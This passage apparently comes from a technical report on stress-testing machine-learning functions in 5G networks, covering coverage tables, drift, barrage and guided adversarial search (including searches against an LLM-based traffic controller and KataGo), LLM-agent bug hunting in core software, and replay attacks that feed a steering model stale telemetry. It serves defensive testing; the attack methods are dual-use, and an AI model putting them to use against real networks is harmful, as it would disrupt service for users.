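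General-purpose models are an extreme case. Feng, Varvarigos and colleagues (2025), in *TelecomTS*, tested several on telemetry from a one-cell 5G laboratory network, where they had deliberately varied the distance to the base station, the phones' movement and the congestion. Three large models pretrained on time series from many fields had average forecasting errors between 0.49 and 0.54, while a plain linear regression for each indicator managed 0.16. (Another simple method did worse than all of them, at 0.70, so simplicity alone wasn't the advantage.)

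*Towards Resilient and Autonomous Networks* gives two reasons for such results. The models' training data contains almost no telecoms signals, and the models split each series into patches, which loses the relations between measurements. Those relations matter when a cell combines the behaviour of hundreds or thousands of users. The laboratory network had only one main phone and a few others to create congestion, so crowds of users can't explain its result. The lack of telecoms data is the more likely cause there, though lost relations between the 18 indicators may have contributed.

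### Changes in the network and its users

Records from the operator's own network avoid most of these problems, but they mainly describe ordinary days. A year of records contains one New Year's Eve and perhaps no major power cut. Records also become outdated as devices change. A new phone may report signal strength a little differently from older ones, and a new kind of device may send data in a pattern that no phone uses. *A Model Drift Detection and Adaptation Framework for 5G Core Networks* (2022) emulated such a change on a prototype core by adding devices with two new sending patterns, one close to the original and one very different in both pattern and frequency.

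Changes to the cells themselves can be just as disruptive. In *RANPILOT*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how adding a cell, a routine upgrade, affected two models in a 5G test network with commercial phones. One model predicted download speeds so that a video player could choose its picture quality, and the other flagged anomalies. After the upgrade, videos stalled often, and the anomaly detector mistook ordinary interference from the new cell for something malicious.

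The researchers cut 20 minutes of telemetry into two-second intervals and compared each with the most similar training data. In the 8% of intervals that had no close match, the error in predicted speed rose above 10 megabits per second. Most of these failures coincided with changes in radio control, such as handovers to or from the new cell. Further training on fresh data took 29 minutes to restore the speed predictor and 20 minutes to restore the anomaly detector. Training from scratch took only a minute or two longer.

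The remedy, RANPilot, prepares a model before the change. An emulator applies the planned upgrade to ten minutes of recorded telemetry. Another model expands the output into an hour of varied examples, which the operator uses for retraining. Once the new cell is live, a short round of further training focuses on the live samples that differ most from normal traffic. The speed predictor then recovered in 1.7 minutes instead of 29. In a test where two radio units shared one link, the anomaly detector started at 89.1% accuracy, compared with 30.3% without preparation. Overall, RANPilot cut recovery times by 85% to 94%.

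This method works only for changes that the operator plans, though. The emulated telemetry was noticeably less realistic for a site that the network had never served. Yu and colleagues say that unplanned changes, such as sudden crowds and new transmitters, need other methods. Attack traffic would be a similar unplanned change.

Users' habits change on a larger scale and usually more slowly. *LEAF* (Liu, Bronzino and colleagues, 2021; later extended) used daily records from up to 898 4G base stations of one American carrier, collected between January 2018 and March 2022, to forecast six indicators 180 days ahead. Every type of model became much worse at predicting download volume in April 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home on fixed broadband. Training on a year of data instead of two weeks made little difference, presumably because neither period contained a lockdown.

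Retraining every week cut the average error for download volume by 40% but increased it for dropped calls by 48%. Dropped calls come in bursts, and each new model learned from only the latest 14 days, so it lost older examples of rare events. Retraining on recent traffic can therefore make a model worse in situations it once handled.

To find where the errors occurred, Liu and colleagues also divided base stations' past download volume into 1,000 ranges and calculated the error in each. In early 2022, the error across one band of fairly high volumes was more than ten times the training error. The training set had no data in a range above that band, and errors were high there too. They labelled the area an "under-training region". Their chart is in effect a coverage table for one variable.

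### Building a coverage table

A full coverage table does the same for several variables at once. The tester chooses the operating variables that should affect the model's decision, divides each into ranges, counts the training samples in every combination of ranges, and marks the combinations with too few.

The variables should include anything on the access map that outsiders can influence, and any other conditions that matter, even if the model is not given direct measurements of them. The boundaries between ranges should fall where the right decision is likely to change. For example, the difference between 85% and 95% load matters more for a steering function than the difference between 15% and 25%.

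For the hypothetical steering function, the tester might choose 6 levels of load, 5 of mobility, 4 mixes of devices, 8 cell configurations and 3 levels of interference. That makes 6 × 5 × 4 × 8 × 3 = 2,880 combinations. A million training samples spread evenly would give each combination about 347.

They won't be. Suppose that each variable stays within its usual ranges 90% of the time, and that the usual ranges are three of the load levels, two of the mobility levels, two device mixes, four configurations and one interference level. Suppose also that the variables are independent and that samples divide evenly among the usual ranges of each variable, and likewise among the unusual ones. All five variables are then in their usual ranges in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of samples, which fall into only 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 1 = 48 combinations. The other rows follow in the same way:

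| Variables outside their usual ranges | Combinations | Expected samples | Average per combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 590,490 | 12,302 |
| One | 312 | 328,050 | 1,051 |
| Two | 792 | 72,900 | 92 |
| Three | 984 | 8,100 | 8 |
| Four | 600 | 450 | 0.75 |
| Five | 144 | 10 | 0.07 |

A tester who marks every combination with an expected count below 30 will mark all of the last three rows. These rows contain 1,728 combinations, or 60% of the table, but less than 1% of the data. At least 284 of these combinations have no samples, because the last two rows have 744 combinations and only 460 samples.

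Thirty is a lenient threshold, because a model could pass 30 independent tests in a combination without a mistake and still plausibly have a true failure rate as high as 10% there. Holding back a tenth of the data for validation would give the 1,728 thin combinations about 856 test samples in total, or about one for every two combinations.

Waiting for more data is not enough by itself, even though the function makes 86.4 million decisions a day, because samples taken one second apart in the same cell are nearly identical. The 1,000 cells produce a million samples in under 17 minutes, and a combination that looks well covered with 347 samples could have been observed in only one cell, for less than six minutes on one evening. The tester should therefore also count how many different cells, days and separate episodes the samples come from.

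Real variables aren't independent, so some combinations have more data than the example suggests and others have less. Some combinations will be physically impossible, and the tester can cross them out. Those that are possible but never occur in normal use, such as the commuter crowd on a Sunday night, have to stay because an attacker may be able to create them.

In *O-RAN-Native Jamming Detection Under Network Heterogeneity*, Gopal, Cintrón and Rouil (2026) give a small real example of why the range of situations in training data matters more than the amount of data. They recorded eight logs on a 5G test network under jamming, varying the number of devices, the jammer's power and the length of its bursts. Only Logs 7 and 8 had bursts of varying length. The best detector trained on the first 70% of Log 8 and tested on the end of it had an F1 score of 0.99. (F1 combines the share of jamming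 that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) When the researchers trained on the other seven logs instead, the best score was 0.89.

The two training sets were about the same size. Gopal and colleagues report 44,254 samples in the seven logs and about 45,600 in the first part of Log 8, though they describe the seven logs as a substantially larger set. The similar sizes strengthen their point, because the amount of data can't explain the difference. The comparison still isn't exact, since one test used only the end of Log 8 and the other used all of it.

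### Where the table fails, and what distance measures add

The table soon becomes too large to manage as variables are added. Five more variables with four ranges each would bring the example to 2.9 million combinations, nearly three for every sample. Counting only pairs of variables would miss all 1,728 of the example's thin combinations, because even the pair of ranges with the fewest samples has about 833.

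Nor can the tester include a variable that nobody has thought of. In 2019, few engineers would have added a row for lockdowns.

A more basic problem is that the table treats each sample separately, so it can't show whether a sequence is new. If a cell's load swung between two ordinary levels every few seconds, each sample would fall in a well-filled combination, but the swinging itself might be new to the model. This may have happened in Log 7, where the jammer's bursts lasted between 10 and 30 seconds at random. The detectors trained on roughly 7,700 samples from the first part of the log, so a table with a row for variable bursts would have shown good coverage. Yet the best conventional classifier caught only 29% of the jamming at the end of the same three-hour recording. Gopal and colleagues attribute this to the irregular bursts. Detectors trained on the other seven logs did much better,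 with an F1 score of about 0.98, but those logs also contained about 13 times as much data, so the improvement could be due to coverage, volume or both. Adding sequences to the table is impractical, since ten successive readings at six load levels can form over 60 million different sequences.

Distance measures avoid the need to choose variables and ranges. They compare a new input with the training samples and report how far away the nearest one is. Yu and colleagues used the highest cosine similarity:

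s(x) = maxᵢ (x · xᵢ) / (‖x‖ ‖xᵢ‖)

Here x is the new sample and xᵢ runs over all the training samples. A value of 1 means that some training sample has the same proportions as x, and the 8% of unfamiliar intervals in their test scored below 0.7. The formula ignores overall size, so s would not change if every measurement doubled. This matters in telecoms, where Feng and colleagues raised one model's F1 score for detecting anomalies from 0.45 to 0.85 by giving it the absolute size of the measurements.

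A tester can make the same comparison using the model's internal representations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer of a neural network computes from an input. Inputs that the network has learned to treat alike usually have similar representations in the later layers, even if their raw telemetry differs. The distance between representations therefore gives less weight to differences that the model ignores. If the model reads sequences, the distance can also reflect the order of the items in them.

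The weakness is that the model may ignore something important. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026) tested this on a model that estimates how a radio signal changes on its way to the antenna. In simulation, they compared distance measures with a direct check of the error, in which the model had to predict some known reference signals that were hidden from it. They set every method to give 5% false alarms under one baseline condition.

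Drift in the internal representation raised an alarm in 59% of time windows from a type of channel that the model had never seen but handled well, and it missed the harm when devices moved faster on a familiar type of channel. Over all conditions, it raised alarms in 58% of harmful windows and 34% of harmless ones, compared with 82% and 9% for the direct check. Drift in the raw inputs raised alarms in 38% of harmful windows and 31% of harmless ones. Distance is therefore a reasonable way to rank situations for testing, but testers who treat it as a measure of failure will waste effort on harmless new situations and overlook some real faults.

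### From accidental failures to deliberate ones

The upgraded test network and the carrier's forecasts failed without anyone looking for a weak spot. These failures show that ordinary events can push a working model into conditions it handles badly, where it may stay for half an hour or for months. Whether an outsider could cause a similar failure depends on what caused the original one.

An outsider can't add a cell to the operator's network or put a city into lockdown. The American carrier's forecasts also used daily totals to plan equipment 180 days ahead, so an hour of strange traffic would hardly affect them. The upgraded test network is more relevant because its failures clustered around control changes such as handovers involving the new cell, and people with phones can cause many handovers by walking back and forth. A new mast is also visible from the street, so an attacker can see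 where and when to try. But Yu and colleagues didn't test whether repeated handovers made the failures more frequent, or whether someone without the logs could have found the pattern.

The jamming logs come closest to a deliberate attack, because whoever runs the jammer sets the length of its bursts. Even there, the researchers chose the lengths at random rather than searching for ones the detector missed.

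Accidental failures can make the threat look smaller or larger than it is. Unfamiliar traffic appeared in only 8% of the intervals after the upgrade, but an attacker might be able to raise that share. On the other hand, a new cell changes many measurements for every user at once, while an attacker's few phones change only some of them.

The tester can use the access map to decide which gaps to examine first. In the worked example, an attacker with phones can change the load, the mobility and the mix of devices, and can choose a configuration by going to a different cell. Changing the interference much would usually take a transmitter. At the usual interference level, an attacker with only phones could therefore target at most 336 of the 1,728 thin combinations. They might reach more if they waited for interference to rise by itself.

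## Testing with large volumes of generated traffic

A defender can try a barrage attack on their own function before an outsider does, by sending large volumes of varied traffic through a copy of it and looking for decisions that are much worse than they should be. Unlike an attacker with phones, the defender can read every decision directly and restart the network from any earlier state. A good place to start is traffic that the training data covers poorly.

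### Running a barrage test

The test needs a testbed with test subscriptions and no connection to the live network. This can be a simulator or real base stations in a shielded room. The tester uses the same version of the model that is in service, but frozen so that it can't learn during the test. They also keep the test telemetry out of the operator's training data, where it could poison the next version of the model.

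The traffic has to be valid but varied. Malformed messages mostly test the protocol software, which rejects them or crashes before the model receives anything. For the hypothetical steering function, the generator might pick a situation at random, such as 180 devices in the cell, most of them moving at walking pace, with one neighbouring cell at 90% load, and then simulate phones to match. The generated traffic should stay within the limits set by the access map. If an attacker could plausibly bring 100 phones to a cell, testers learn little about the threat from simulating 5,000 hostile phones.

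Generative models could supply some of the variety in test conditions. *The Role of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Testing and Automation* (2026) proposes using them to create traffic patterns, user behaviour and interference for O-RAN tests, from typical to extreme. Because these models learn from existing data, they may reproduce the gaps in the operator's records. A generator that sets the operating variables directly can combine a commuter crowd with quiet neighbouring cells even if no record contains both.

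The testbed then converts the traffic into model inputs, ideally with the same monitoring software as the live network, including its delays and rounding. Writing telemetry straight into the model is much faster, but it can produce inputs that no traffic could cause, such as a fully loaded cell with no devices in it. *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* (Jin and Apostolaki, 2024) addresses this problem for models that classify network traffic, where a useful test input has to correspond to packets that someone could really send. Even with this restriction, the paper reports that research-grade classifiers were about 70% vulnerable to its generated inputs. A reasonable compromise is to search for failures with artificial telemetry and then confirm each one with traffic.

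Next, the tester compares each decision with a reference answer, which comes from a trusted rule, optimiser or simulator. The simulator saves the state of the network, applies the model's decision and runs for perhaps 30 seconds. It then goes back to the saved state, applies the reference answer and runs again with the same random events. The result is a gap:

gap(x) = Q_ref(x) − Q_model(x)

Here x is the situation and Q is the quality of service that follows each decision. The tester decides before the test how large a gap counts as a failure, for example a loss of a fifth of total throughput, because a threshold chosen afterwards could make almost any result look good or bad.

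One weak spot can cause thousands of failures, so the tester groups failures that share the same conditions. In *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control*, Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues (2026) calculate a score that helps identify which conditions matter. They replace one input at a time with other valid values and measure how far the gap falls on average. If changing the neighbour's load removes most of the gap and changing the mix of devices hardly affects it, the tester includes only the load in the description of the failure. Alizadeh and colleagues use the score to steer a search, but it is also suitable for grouping failures.

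The last step is to reproduce each group with newly generated traffic and different random events. An attacker could rely on a failure that returns in 19 out of 20 runs, while one that never returns may have been chance. The tester should also repeat the run with a simple rule in place of the model. If users suffer just as much, the traffic probably filled the cell or triggered a software fault. In the flooding study described earlier, a similar comparison showed that most of the damage was ordinary starvation.

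### Packets and model queries

Traffic generators usually report their output in packets, which is a poor measure of how thoroughly a test covers a model. In the steering example, 10,000 packets sent through one cell in a second produce only one query. At the same rate, a power-saving function that receives one summary every 15 minutes would get one query from nine million packets.

The averaging also removes most of the variety within a window. If the generator gives each of the 10,000 packets a random size, the average size will differ from one second to the next by only about 1% of the spread between individual packets (one divided by the square root of 10,000), so the model receives almost the same input every second. To vary the input, the generator has to set new conditions for each window and hold them until the window ends. If the model also takes recent history as input, the generator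 has to vary the order of the windows too.

The amount of traffic in one query differs between functions. *GENET* (Xia, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) studies three learned policies from wired and wireless networking. One chooses the picture quality for each chunk of a video, another adjusts a sender's transmission rate once per time interval, and the third assigns each incoming request to a server. A million packets might lead to only a few hundred decisions by the video policy, so a test report should state the number of decisions.

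### Choosing the reference answer

Some situations are hard for any method, so poor service doesn't show that a model decided badly. Liu and Yang (2025) make this point in *Adversarial Training* about models that allocate radio resources. A weaker radio channel lowers the data rate whatever the model does, so a search for the lowest data rate finds weak channels rather than bad decisions. Liu and Yang therefore measure how far the model's result falls short of the best achievable one.

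For some problems, an optimiser can calculate the best possible result. Any shortfall in the model's result is then real, at least within the optimiser's simplified description of the network. The calculation can be slow, and for a large network it may be infeasible. It may also use information that the model could not have had. For video streaming, researchers often calculate the optimum from the true future bandwidth, so a large gap may only mean that the bandwidth was unpredictable.

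Xia and colleagues give an example with two sets of bandwidth recordings, the first with small, frequent fluctuations and the second with large, rare ones. Their video policy was further from the optimum on the first set, but more training on that set barely helped and made the policy worse on the second. Training on the second set improved performance on both. A tester who ranked failures by distance from the optimum would have started with the failures that were hardest to fix.

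Their alternative is to compare the model with an established rule. If a simple rule does better with the same information, the model had room to improve, so this comparison causes few false alarms. But it misses cases where both do badly. For instance, Cubic, a widely used rule for setting transmission rates, copes poorly with random packet loss. Xia and colleagues found that their learned policy was rarely worse than Cubic as the loss rate varied, so Cubic would have been a poor reference for that condition.

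Rules in commercial use can also be further from the optimum than their operators realise. *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (2023) examined a traffic-routing rule used in a production network and found realistic demands for which it could need 30% more capacity than the optimum. A model that matched this rule would pass every test while wasting nearly a quarter of the capacity. The tester can reduce this problem by using several rules and taking the best result each time, as Xia and colleagues suggest.

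A technical specification is the most definite reference where it applies. *AI5GTest* (2025) describes an automated system that checks O-RAN equipment by comparing the signalling messages it sends with the sequence the standards require. Its evaluation used 24 test cases, half of them run over the air. Comparing messages this way can establish whether a handover followed the correct procedure, but not whether the handover was a good choice, because no standard lists the right cell for each phone at each moment.

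The measure of quality needs as much care as the reference. *CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) targeted congestion controllers, which set how fast a sender transmits. Its first search earned more reward when a controller left more bandwidth unused and when queuing delay was longer. The search drove some controllers to transmit less, but this also shortened the queues, so it was unclear whether those controllers were doing worse overall. The researchers then rewarded the search only for unused bandwidth and penalised it when delay fell below its usual level. A tester of the steering function faces the same problem if a decision lowers throughput but also prevents dropped calls.

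The hypothetical operator could sensibly run two or three rules on every test and an optimiser on a random sample. It should also run the optimiser on cases where service was poor but the model did as well as the rules, because comparison with the rules alone could miss a model failure there.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose that the model fails in some region of situations and that each test has a probability p of landing there. One test misses the region with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of hitting it at least once is therefore:

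1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, (1 − p)ⁿ must equal 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the tester needs roughly 3/p tests.

If the probability of failure per test, p, is 0.00001, about 300,000 tests are needed. At one decision per second, they take 3.5 days, or 50 minutes with 100 simulated cells running at once. Stopping after 100,000 tests would give only a 63% chance of seeing the failure.

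| Chance of hitting the region in one test | Tests for a 95% chance | At one decision per second | With 100 simulated cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes | 30 seconds |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3.5 days | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 35 days | 8 hours |
| 1 in 14.4 million | 43 million | 500 days | 5 days |

The bottom row is the average for the rarest combinations in the earlier coverage table, if the generator imitates natural traffic. A generator that chose evenly among all 2,880 combinations would need only about 8,600 tests to have a 95% chance of hitting a particular one, which takes 2.4 hours at one decision per second. Changing the mix of traffic can therefore save far more time than adding simulated cells. These figures apply if the model fails throughout the combination. If it fails in a tenth of it, the tester needs ten times as many tests.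 A reference answer that misses half of the failures also doubles the number of tests needed.

The formula also gives an upper limit on the failure rate when no test fails. If the rate were above 3/n, n tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. After 300,000 tests without a failure, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 100,000. At 86.4 million decisions a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean more than 800 bad decisions daily.

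That limit applies only to the mix of traffic in the test. If one generated situation in a million is a Sunday-night rush, there is a 74% chance that 300,000 tests include none, in which case the model could fail in every such rush without affecting the result. An attacker would create the rush on purpose, so its rarity in the test traffic offers no protection.

The tester can make narrower claims that are better supported. In the coverage example, an attacker with phones could reach 336 thinly covered combinations. Running 300 tests in each takes 28 hours at one decision per second, or 17 minutes with 100 simulated cells running in parallel. If a combination shows no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1% for the traffic the generator produces within it. With so many combinations, some will pass by luck. If all 336 had a true failure rate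 of 1%, about 16 would still show no failures.

All these figures assume that the tests are independent, but consecutive seconds in one cell are not. If conditions last about a minute, 300,000 seconds of simulation equal roughly 5,000 independent tests, and a run with no failures rules out only failure rates above 0.06%. The tester can avoid this by loading a new situation for each test. With 100 simulated cells, each cell also needs its own random events; otherwise the testbed runs the same test 100 times.

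### Guided search

Random generation spends most of its tests on situations that the model handles well. A guided search uses earlier results to choose the next test. If raising the load on a neighbouring cell widened the gap, the search raises it further or combines it with another change. *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples* (Gilad, Jay and colleagues, 2019) describes an early search for conditions in which a network protocol performs badly although good performance is feasible. *AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026) generates such conditions automatically for congestion control and other protocols.

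Alizadeh and colleagues make the clearest case for guiding the search, with a tool called LENS. One of its targets was a controller, built on a large language model, that divides traffic among the paths of a wide-area network. The controller was more than 99.5% accurate on test data. LENS starts from a valid set of traffic demands, changes several at once, and receives as its reward the gap between the controller's performance and the optimum. It uses reinforcement learning to learn which kinds of change tend to widen the gap. After each stage, it freezes the demands that contribute most and keeps varying the rest. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which lacks this step, found much smaller gaps.

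LENS found demands for which the optimum carried more traffic than the controller did, by 57.5% of the network's total link capacity. When the researchers limited each demand and the total demand to the largest values in the training data, the gap was still 15.4%, nearly three times the largest that random search or two simpler guided methods could find. Controllers that don't use language models can have the same weakness. Alizadeh and colleagues tested one based on a different kind of neural network, which was also more than 99.5% accurate, and found gaps of 64.7% without the limits and 9.4% with them.

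LENS was also tested on a system that assigns processors to computing jobs. The system's largest gap on test data was 4 units of throughput, but LENS found gaps of more than 100 units using inputs that had to stay close to the training samples. A coverage table would probably not have marked these situations as thinly covered. The tester should therefore aim part of the barrage at well-covered situations, and shouldn't assume that every failure comes from missing data.

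None of these targets is part of a mobile network. LENS could also set every traffic demand exactly and read the exact gap after a test, which an attacker using phones can't do. The experiments are good evidence of what a defender could find, but much weaker evidence of what an outside attacker could find.

Chen and colleagues' study of congestion controllers shows how tests can become unrealistic. Their search varied a link's bandwidth between 1 and 96 megabits per second. Without further limits, it jumped between the extremes, which would defeat almost any controller. The researchers then capped the average change per step at 48 megabits per second, although this still allows swings of half the range at every step.

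With that cap, a learned controller called Orca used 95.6% of the available bandwidth under random variations and 85.5% under variations that the search designed for it. Its average queuing delay rose from 13 to 62 milliseconds. This comparison favors guided search, because the random figure is an average over ten bandwidth patterns and the guided figure comes from the worst pattern that the search produced. The comparison in LENS was fairer because it used the largest gap that each method found.

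The learned controllers were harder to disrupt than the rule-based ones. In the worst cases, bandwidth use fell by 7 and 12 percentage points for the two learned controllers and by 17 to 30 points for four rule-based controllers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the learned controllers' faster reactions to changes in bandwidth. A learned function isn't necessarily more fragile than the rule it replaces, which is another reason to run both in a barrage test.

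Patterns designed for one controller often did more harm to another. Cubic used 86.8% of the bandwidth under the pattern designed for it, but only 75.7% under one designed for another controller. Queuing delay was lower in the second case, so part of the drop may be the usual trade-off between bandwidth use and delay. Testers should keep the bad cases they find and try them on other models, including later versions of the same one.

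One of the conventional controllers failed in a way that single-step tests would miss. No single rise and fall in bandwidth did much harm, but the queue grew a little each time until the measured delay crossed a threshold. The controller then cut its transmission rate sharply, just as more bandwidth was becoming available. A steering function that counts recent failed handovers could have a similar weakness, so the search should be able to vary whole sequences.

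Guided search can also work with very few tests if a handful of parameters describe the situation. Xia and colleagues describe each network environment with five or six, such as the bandwidth range and how often it changes. In their tests, learned policies beat rule-based ones on average but did worse in a substantial fraction of environments, and their search looks for the settings where the learned policies fall furthest behind. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which estimates this gap across all settings from the results so far and picks a promising setting to try next. By default it tries 15 settings, with ten random environments for each.

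A defender who has the model itself can do better still. Namyar, Schapira and colleagues, in *End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems*, report that a search with partial knowledge of a system's workings is faster than local search without it and finds substantially worse cases. Liu and Yang use the model's gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the input widens the gap fastest:

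x′ = x + ε g / ‖g‖

Here g is the gradient of the gap at the situation x, and ε is the size of the step. The method estimates the optimum's contribution to the gradient without running an optimiser, by assuming that the trained model is nearly optimal on its own training data. Repeating small steps then leads from familiar situations to unfamiliar ones where the model does worse. The method needs a formula for the quality of service, which a radio allocation problem may have but a steering function probably doesn't.

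If the gap is zero everywhere except in one small region, earlier results give no information about where that region is, so a guided search does no better than a random one. The tester also cannot apply the 3/n rule to a guided search that finds nothing, because each test depends on the ones before it. A barrage test therefore needs guided search to find failures and random tests to put an upper bound on how often they occur.

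The board game Go provides a striking example of guided search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an automated opponent against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo and was trained with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, yet amateurs could beat it. It won by steering the game into an unusual position, a ring of stones that KataGo failed to protect. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three repairs. Training on examples of the trick stopped the original opponent completely, but a retrained one won 92% of its games using 8% of the computing used for the repair. After nine rounds of alternating attack and repair, the program still lost 81% of its games to a new opponent trained with under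 5% of the program's training compute. The third repair, a different type of neural network, had the same weakness. The opponents could query a copy of the program without limit. Few outsiders could do this with an operator's model, but a defender can. After any repair, the defender should run a new search as well as retest the old failures.

### The contrast with faults in protocol code

Automated search has also become good at finding faults in the software around the model, where the results are much easier to confirm. *Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks through Multi-Agent Flaw Discovery* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes iFinder, a system that looks for places where core network software acts on a message without checking it properly. Many components skip these checks because their designers assumed that only other trusted components could reach them.

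iFinder uses several agents based on a large language model. They start with six patterns drawn from 22 known flaws, such as reading a mandatory field without checking that it is present. One agent searches the code for matches. Another consults the 3GPP standards to find the earlier steps of the same procedure, then reads the code for those steps in case the missing check is there. A third writes a test message, sends it to the software on a testbed and revises it according to the logs, up to five times.

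iFinder found 84 previously unknown flaws in seven open-source 4G and 5G cores. Developers confirmed 83 of them, and 81 received identifiers in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. In a separate evaluation, iFinder found 15 of the 22 known flaws, and three quarters of all its reports described real flaws. The whole process took about 12 minutes per core.

Code testers can usually recognize a failure easily, because the program either crashes or breaks a written requirement. One of the most serious flaws caused no crash. The software accepted two forwarding rules with the same identifier, which let an attacker redirect a user's traffic. Lin and colleagues reproduced the flaw on two commercial 5G cores. But identifiers were clearly required to be unique, so anyone could check whether the software enforced this.

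iFinder's remaining false reports came from test messages that did crash the software, but through a different fault from the one the agents had identified. *Drishti* (2026), another AI-led audit of 5G cores, concludes that candidate flaws are increasingly easy to generate and that the remaining task is to establish their effect on real operators. It produced three findings in two open-source cores, including a two-byte input that made a core function run out of memory and stop within 6.2 seconds.

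A steering model's mistakes are harder to detect, reproduce and fix than crashes caused by malformed messages. The traffic is valid and the decision has the correct format, so testers can identify a mistake only by comparing the decision with a reference that may itself be wrong. Reproducing the mistake may require hundreds of phones to be arranged in the right way, whereas a malformed message often crashes the same version of a program every time. A developer can add a missing check to stop every message that would have exploited its absence, but a model has no corresponding line of code to correct because the same calculation produces its good and bad decisions.

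Both types of fault can appear in the same barrage test. In 14 of iFinder's 84 flaws, repeated requests use up memory or another limited resource until a component crashes. High-volume test traffic could trigger such a fault, and the resulting dropped connections might look like bad steering. The tester should therefore fix known faults in the core software before the barrage begins and discard any test during which a component restarted.

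## Testing with recorded and replayed traffic

Recorded traffic preserves the detailed order in which real crowds arrive, move about and leave. Generated traffic varies the conditions that a tester has thought of, but rarely reproduces that order. The tester can replay a recording on the testbed under changed conditions to see whether a function that handled the original events still works. Attackers can use recordings too, and what they can achieve depends on what they have recorded.

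### Four things that can be replayed

An attacker can replay protocol messages, radio signals, telemetry reports or patterns of behaviour. A defence against one of these often does nothing against the others.

| What the attacker replays | Example | What can reject an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol message | A phone's recorded request to the core network | 5G's counters and integrity codes, where they apply |
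| Radio signal | The waveform of a phone's transmission, or the reflections from someone walking | Checks on the contents, if the receiver decodes any |
| Telemetry report | Last night's load figures for a cell | A sequence number or a secure link, if the operator uses one |
| Pattern of behaviour | Monday's station rush, acted out by other phones | Nothing, because every session is new |

Replay attacks have traditionally targeted protocol messages. For example, *6G Security and Resiliency Considerations* (Thermos, 2025) lists replayed authentication signalling as a way to gain unauthorised access to 6G networks. The attacker in this case is trying to enter the network rather than mislead a model.

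Radio signals can mislead a function that analyses the signal itself. A base station may sense movement from reflections, or recognise a phone by small imperfections in its transmitter, without decoding a message, so protecting the message's contents doesn't help.

An attacker who wants to replay telemetry needs a position inside the network or control of something that reports to it. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey of O-RAN data, describes false reports sent by spoofing on the E2 interface and false measurements sent by botnets of compromised phones. An attacker could use either route to send old genuine data instead of invented data. A pattern of behaviour is the easiest of the four to replay, since the attacker needs only phones with valid subscriptions.

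### How 5G rejects a repeated message

When a phone registers, the phone and the core network prove to each other that they hold the same secret, and then derive session keys from it. After that, they protect their signalling as follows:

1. The sender gives each message a count, one higher than the last. Between the phone and the core, the count has 24 bits. Only the lowest eight travel with the message, and both ends keep track of the rest.
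2. The sender feeds the key, the count, the direction of travel and the message itself into an integrity algorithm, and attaches the resulting 32-bit code.
3. The receiver works out the full count, recalculates the code and discards the message if the two codes differ.
4. The receiver accepts each count only once under the same key.

Suppose an attacker records message 57 and sends it again when the latest count is 300. The eight visible bits still read 57. The receiver treats it as message 313, the next one whose count ends in those bits, and calculates a code that doesn't match the old one. If the attacker replays the message at once, the receiver rejects it because it has already used count 57. If the phone has since registered again with new keys, the old code doesn't match. Signalling between the phone and the base station works the same way, with a 32-bit count.

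Some messages lack this protection. A phone sends its first connection request, and the base station replies, before the two share any keys. Broadcasts, such as a cell's description of itself and the paging messages that wake phones, go to every phone at once. Operators can choose whether to turn on integrity protection for user data.

The gap in replay protection most relevant to AI functions is in the lower layers of the radio link, below the layer that adds the message authentication code. Phones use these lower layers to report channel quality, beam strength and how much data they have waiting, and a learned scheduler or beam selector may take all three as inputs. An attacker would have to transmit a copied report in the exact slot reserved for the victim's phone, which is much harder than repeating a broadcast. The measurement reports that normally guide handovers are sent at a higher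 layer and carry the code.

Message counters and authentication codes cannot stop an attacker from repeating a pattern of behaviour. They check only that each message is new and comes from a device with the right key. If an attacker's phones reproduce Monday's rush on a Sunday, the protocol accepts the traffic because each phone registers properly and sends new messages with new counts and valid codes.

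### Why normal values can mislead a model

In training, the telemetry x describes the network's state s at about the same moment, and the model learns a decision d(x) that suits s. If an attacker replays x later, the model still returns d(x), but the network is now in a different state, s′. The fault is the mismatch between x and the present time, place or network state, and it can occur even when every value in x is ordinary and d(x) is the correct decision for x.

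General measures of unfamiliarity can miss replayed input completely. If the operator trained the model on the recorded period, an exact copy of the whole input has a similarity score of 1 to the training data, and a coverage table would place it in a combination that already has many examples. If the attacker replays only one cell's report, the input looks less familiar because the model receives old figures for that cell alongside current figures for its neighbours.

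A replayed pattern of behaviour produces accurate telemetry, but the combination of load, hour and cell is new to the model. More training on such combinations could fix the problem. More training on ordinary telemetry wouldn't protect a model from a replayed old report, because even a perfectly trained model would be wrong about a network it can't observe. Training on contradictory reports might help the model learn to discount a figure that its other inputs make implausible.

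### A stale report of an idle cell

Suppose the hypothetical operator's steering function manages two neighbouring cells, A and B, during the evening rush. Each cell can carry 400 megabits per second, and each device needs 2. Cell A serves 180 devices and cell B serves 190, so both are busy but every device gets the speed it needs.

An attacker who can write to the controller's database recorded a report from cell B at three in the morning, when it served 12 devices and had a load of 6%. The attacker now substitutes this report every second. The function sees a busy cell next to an idle one, and pushes 30% of cell A's devices towards cell B at each decision. If the handovers finish before the next decision, the result is:

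| After decision | Devices in A | Devices in B | Devices reported in B | Traffic carried (megabits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
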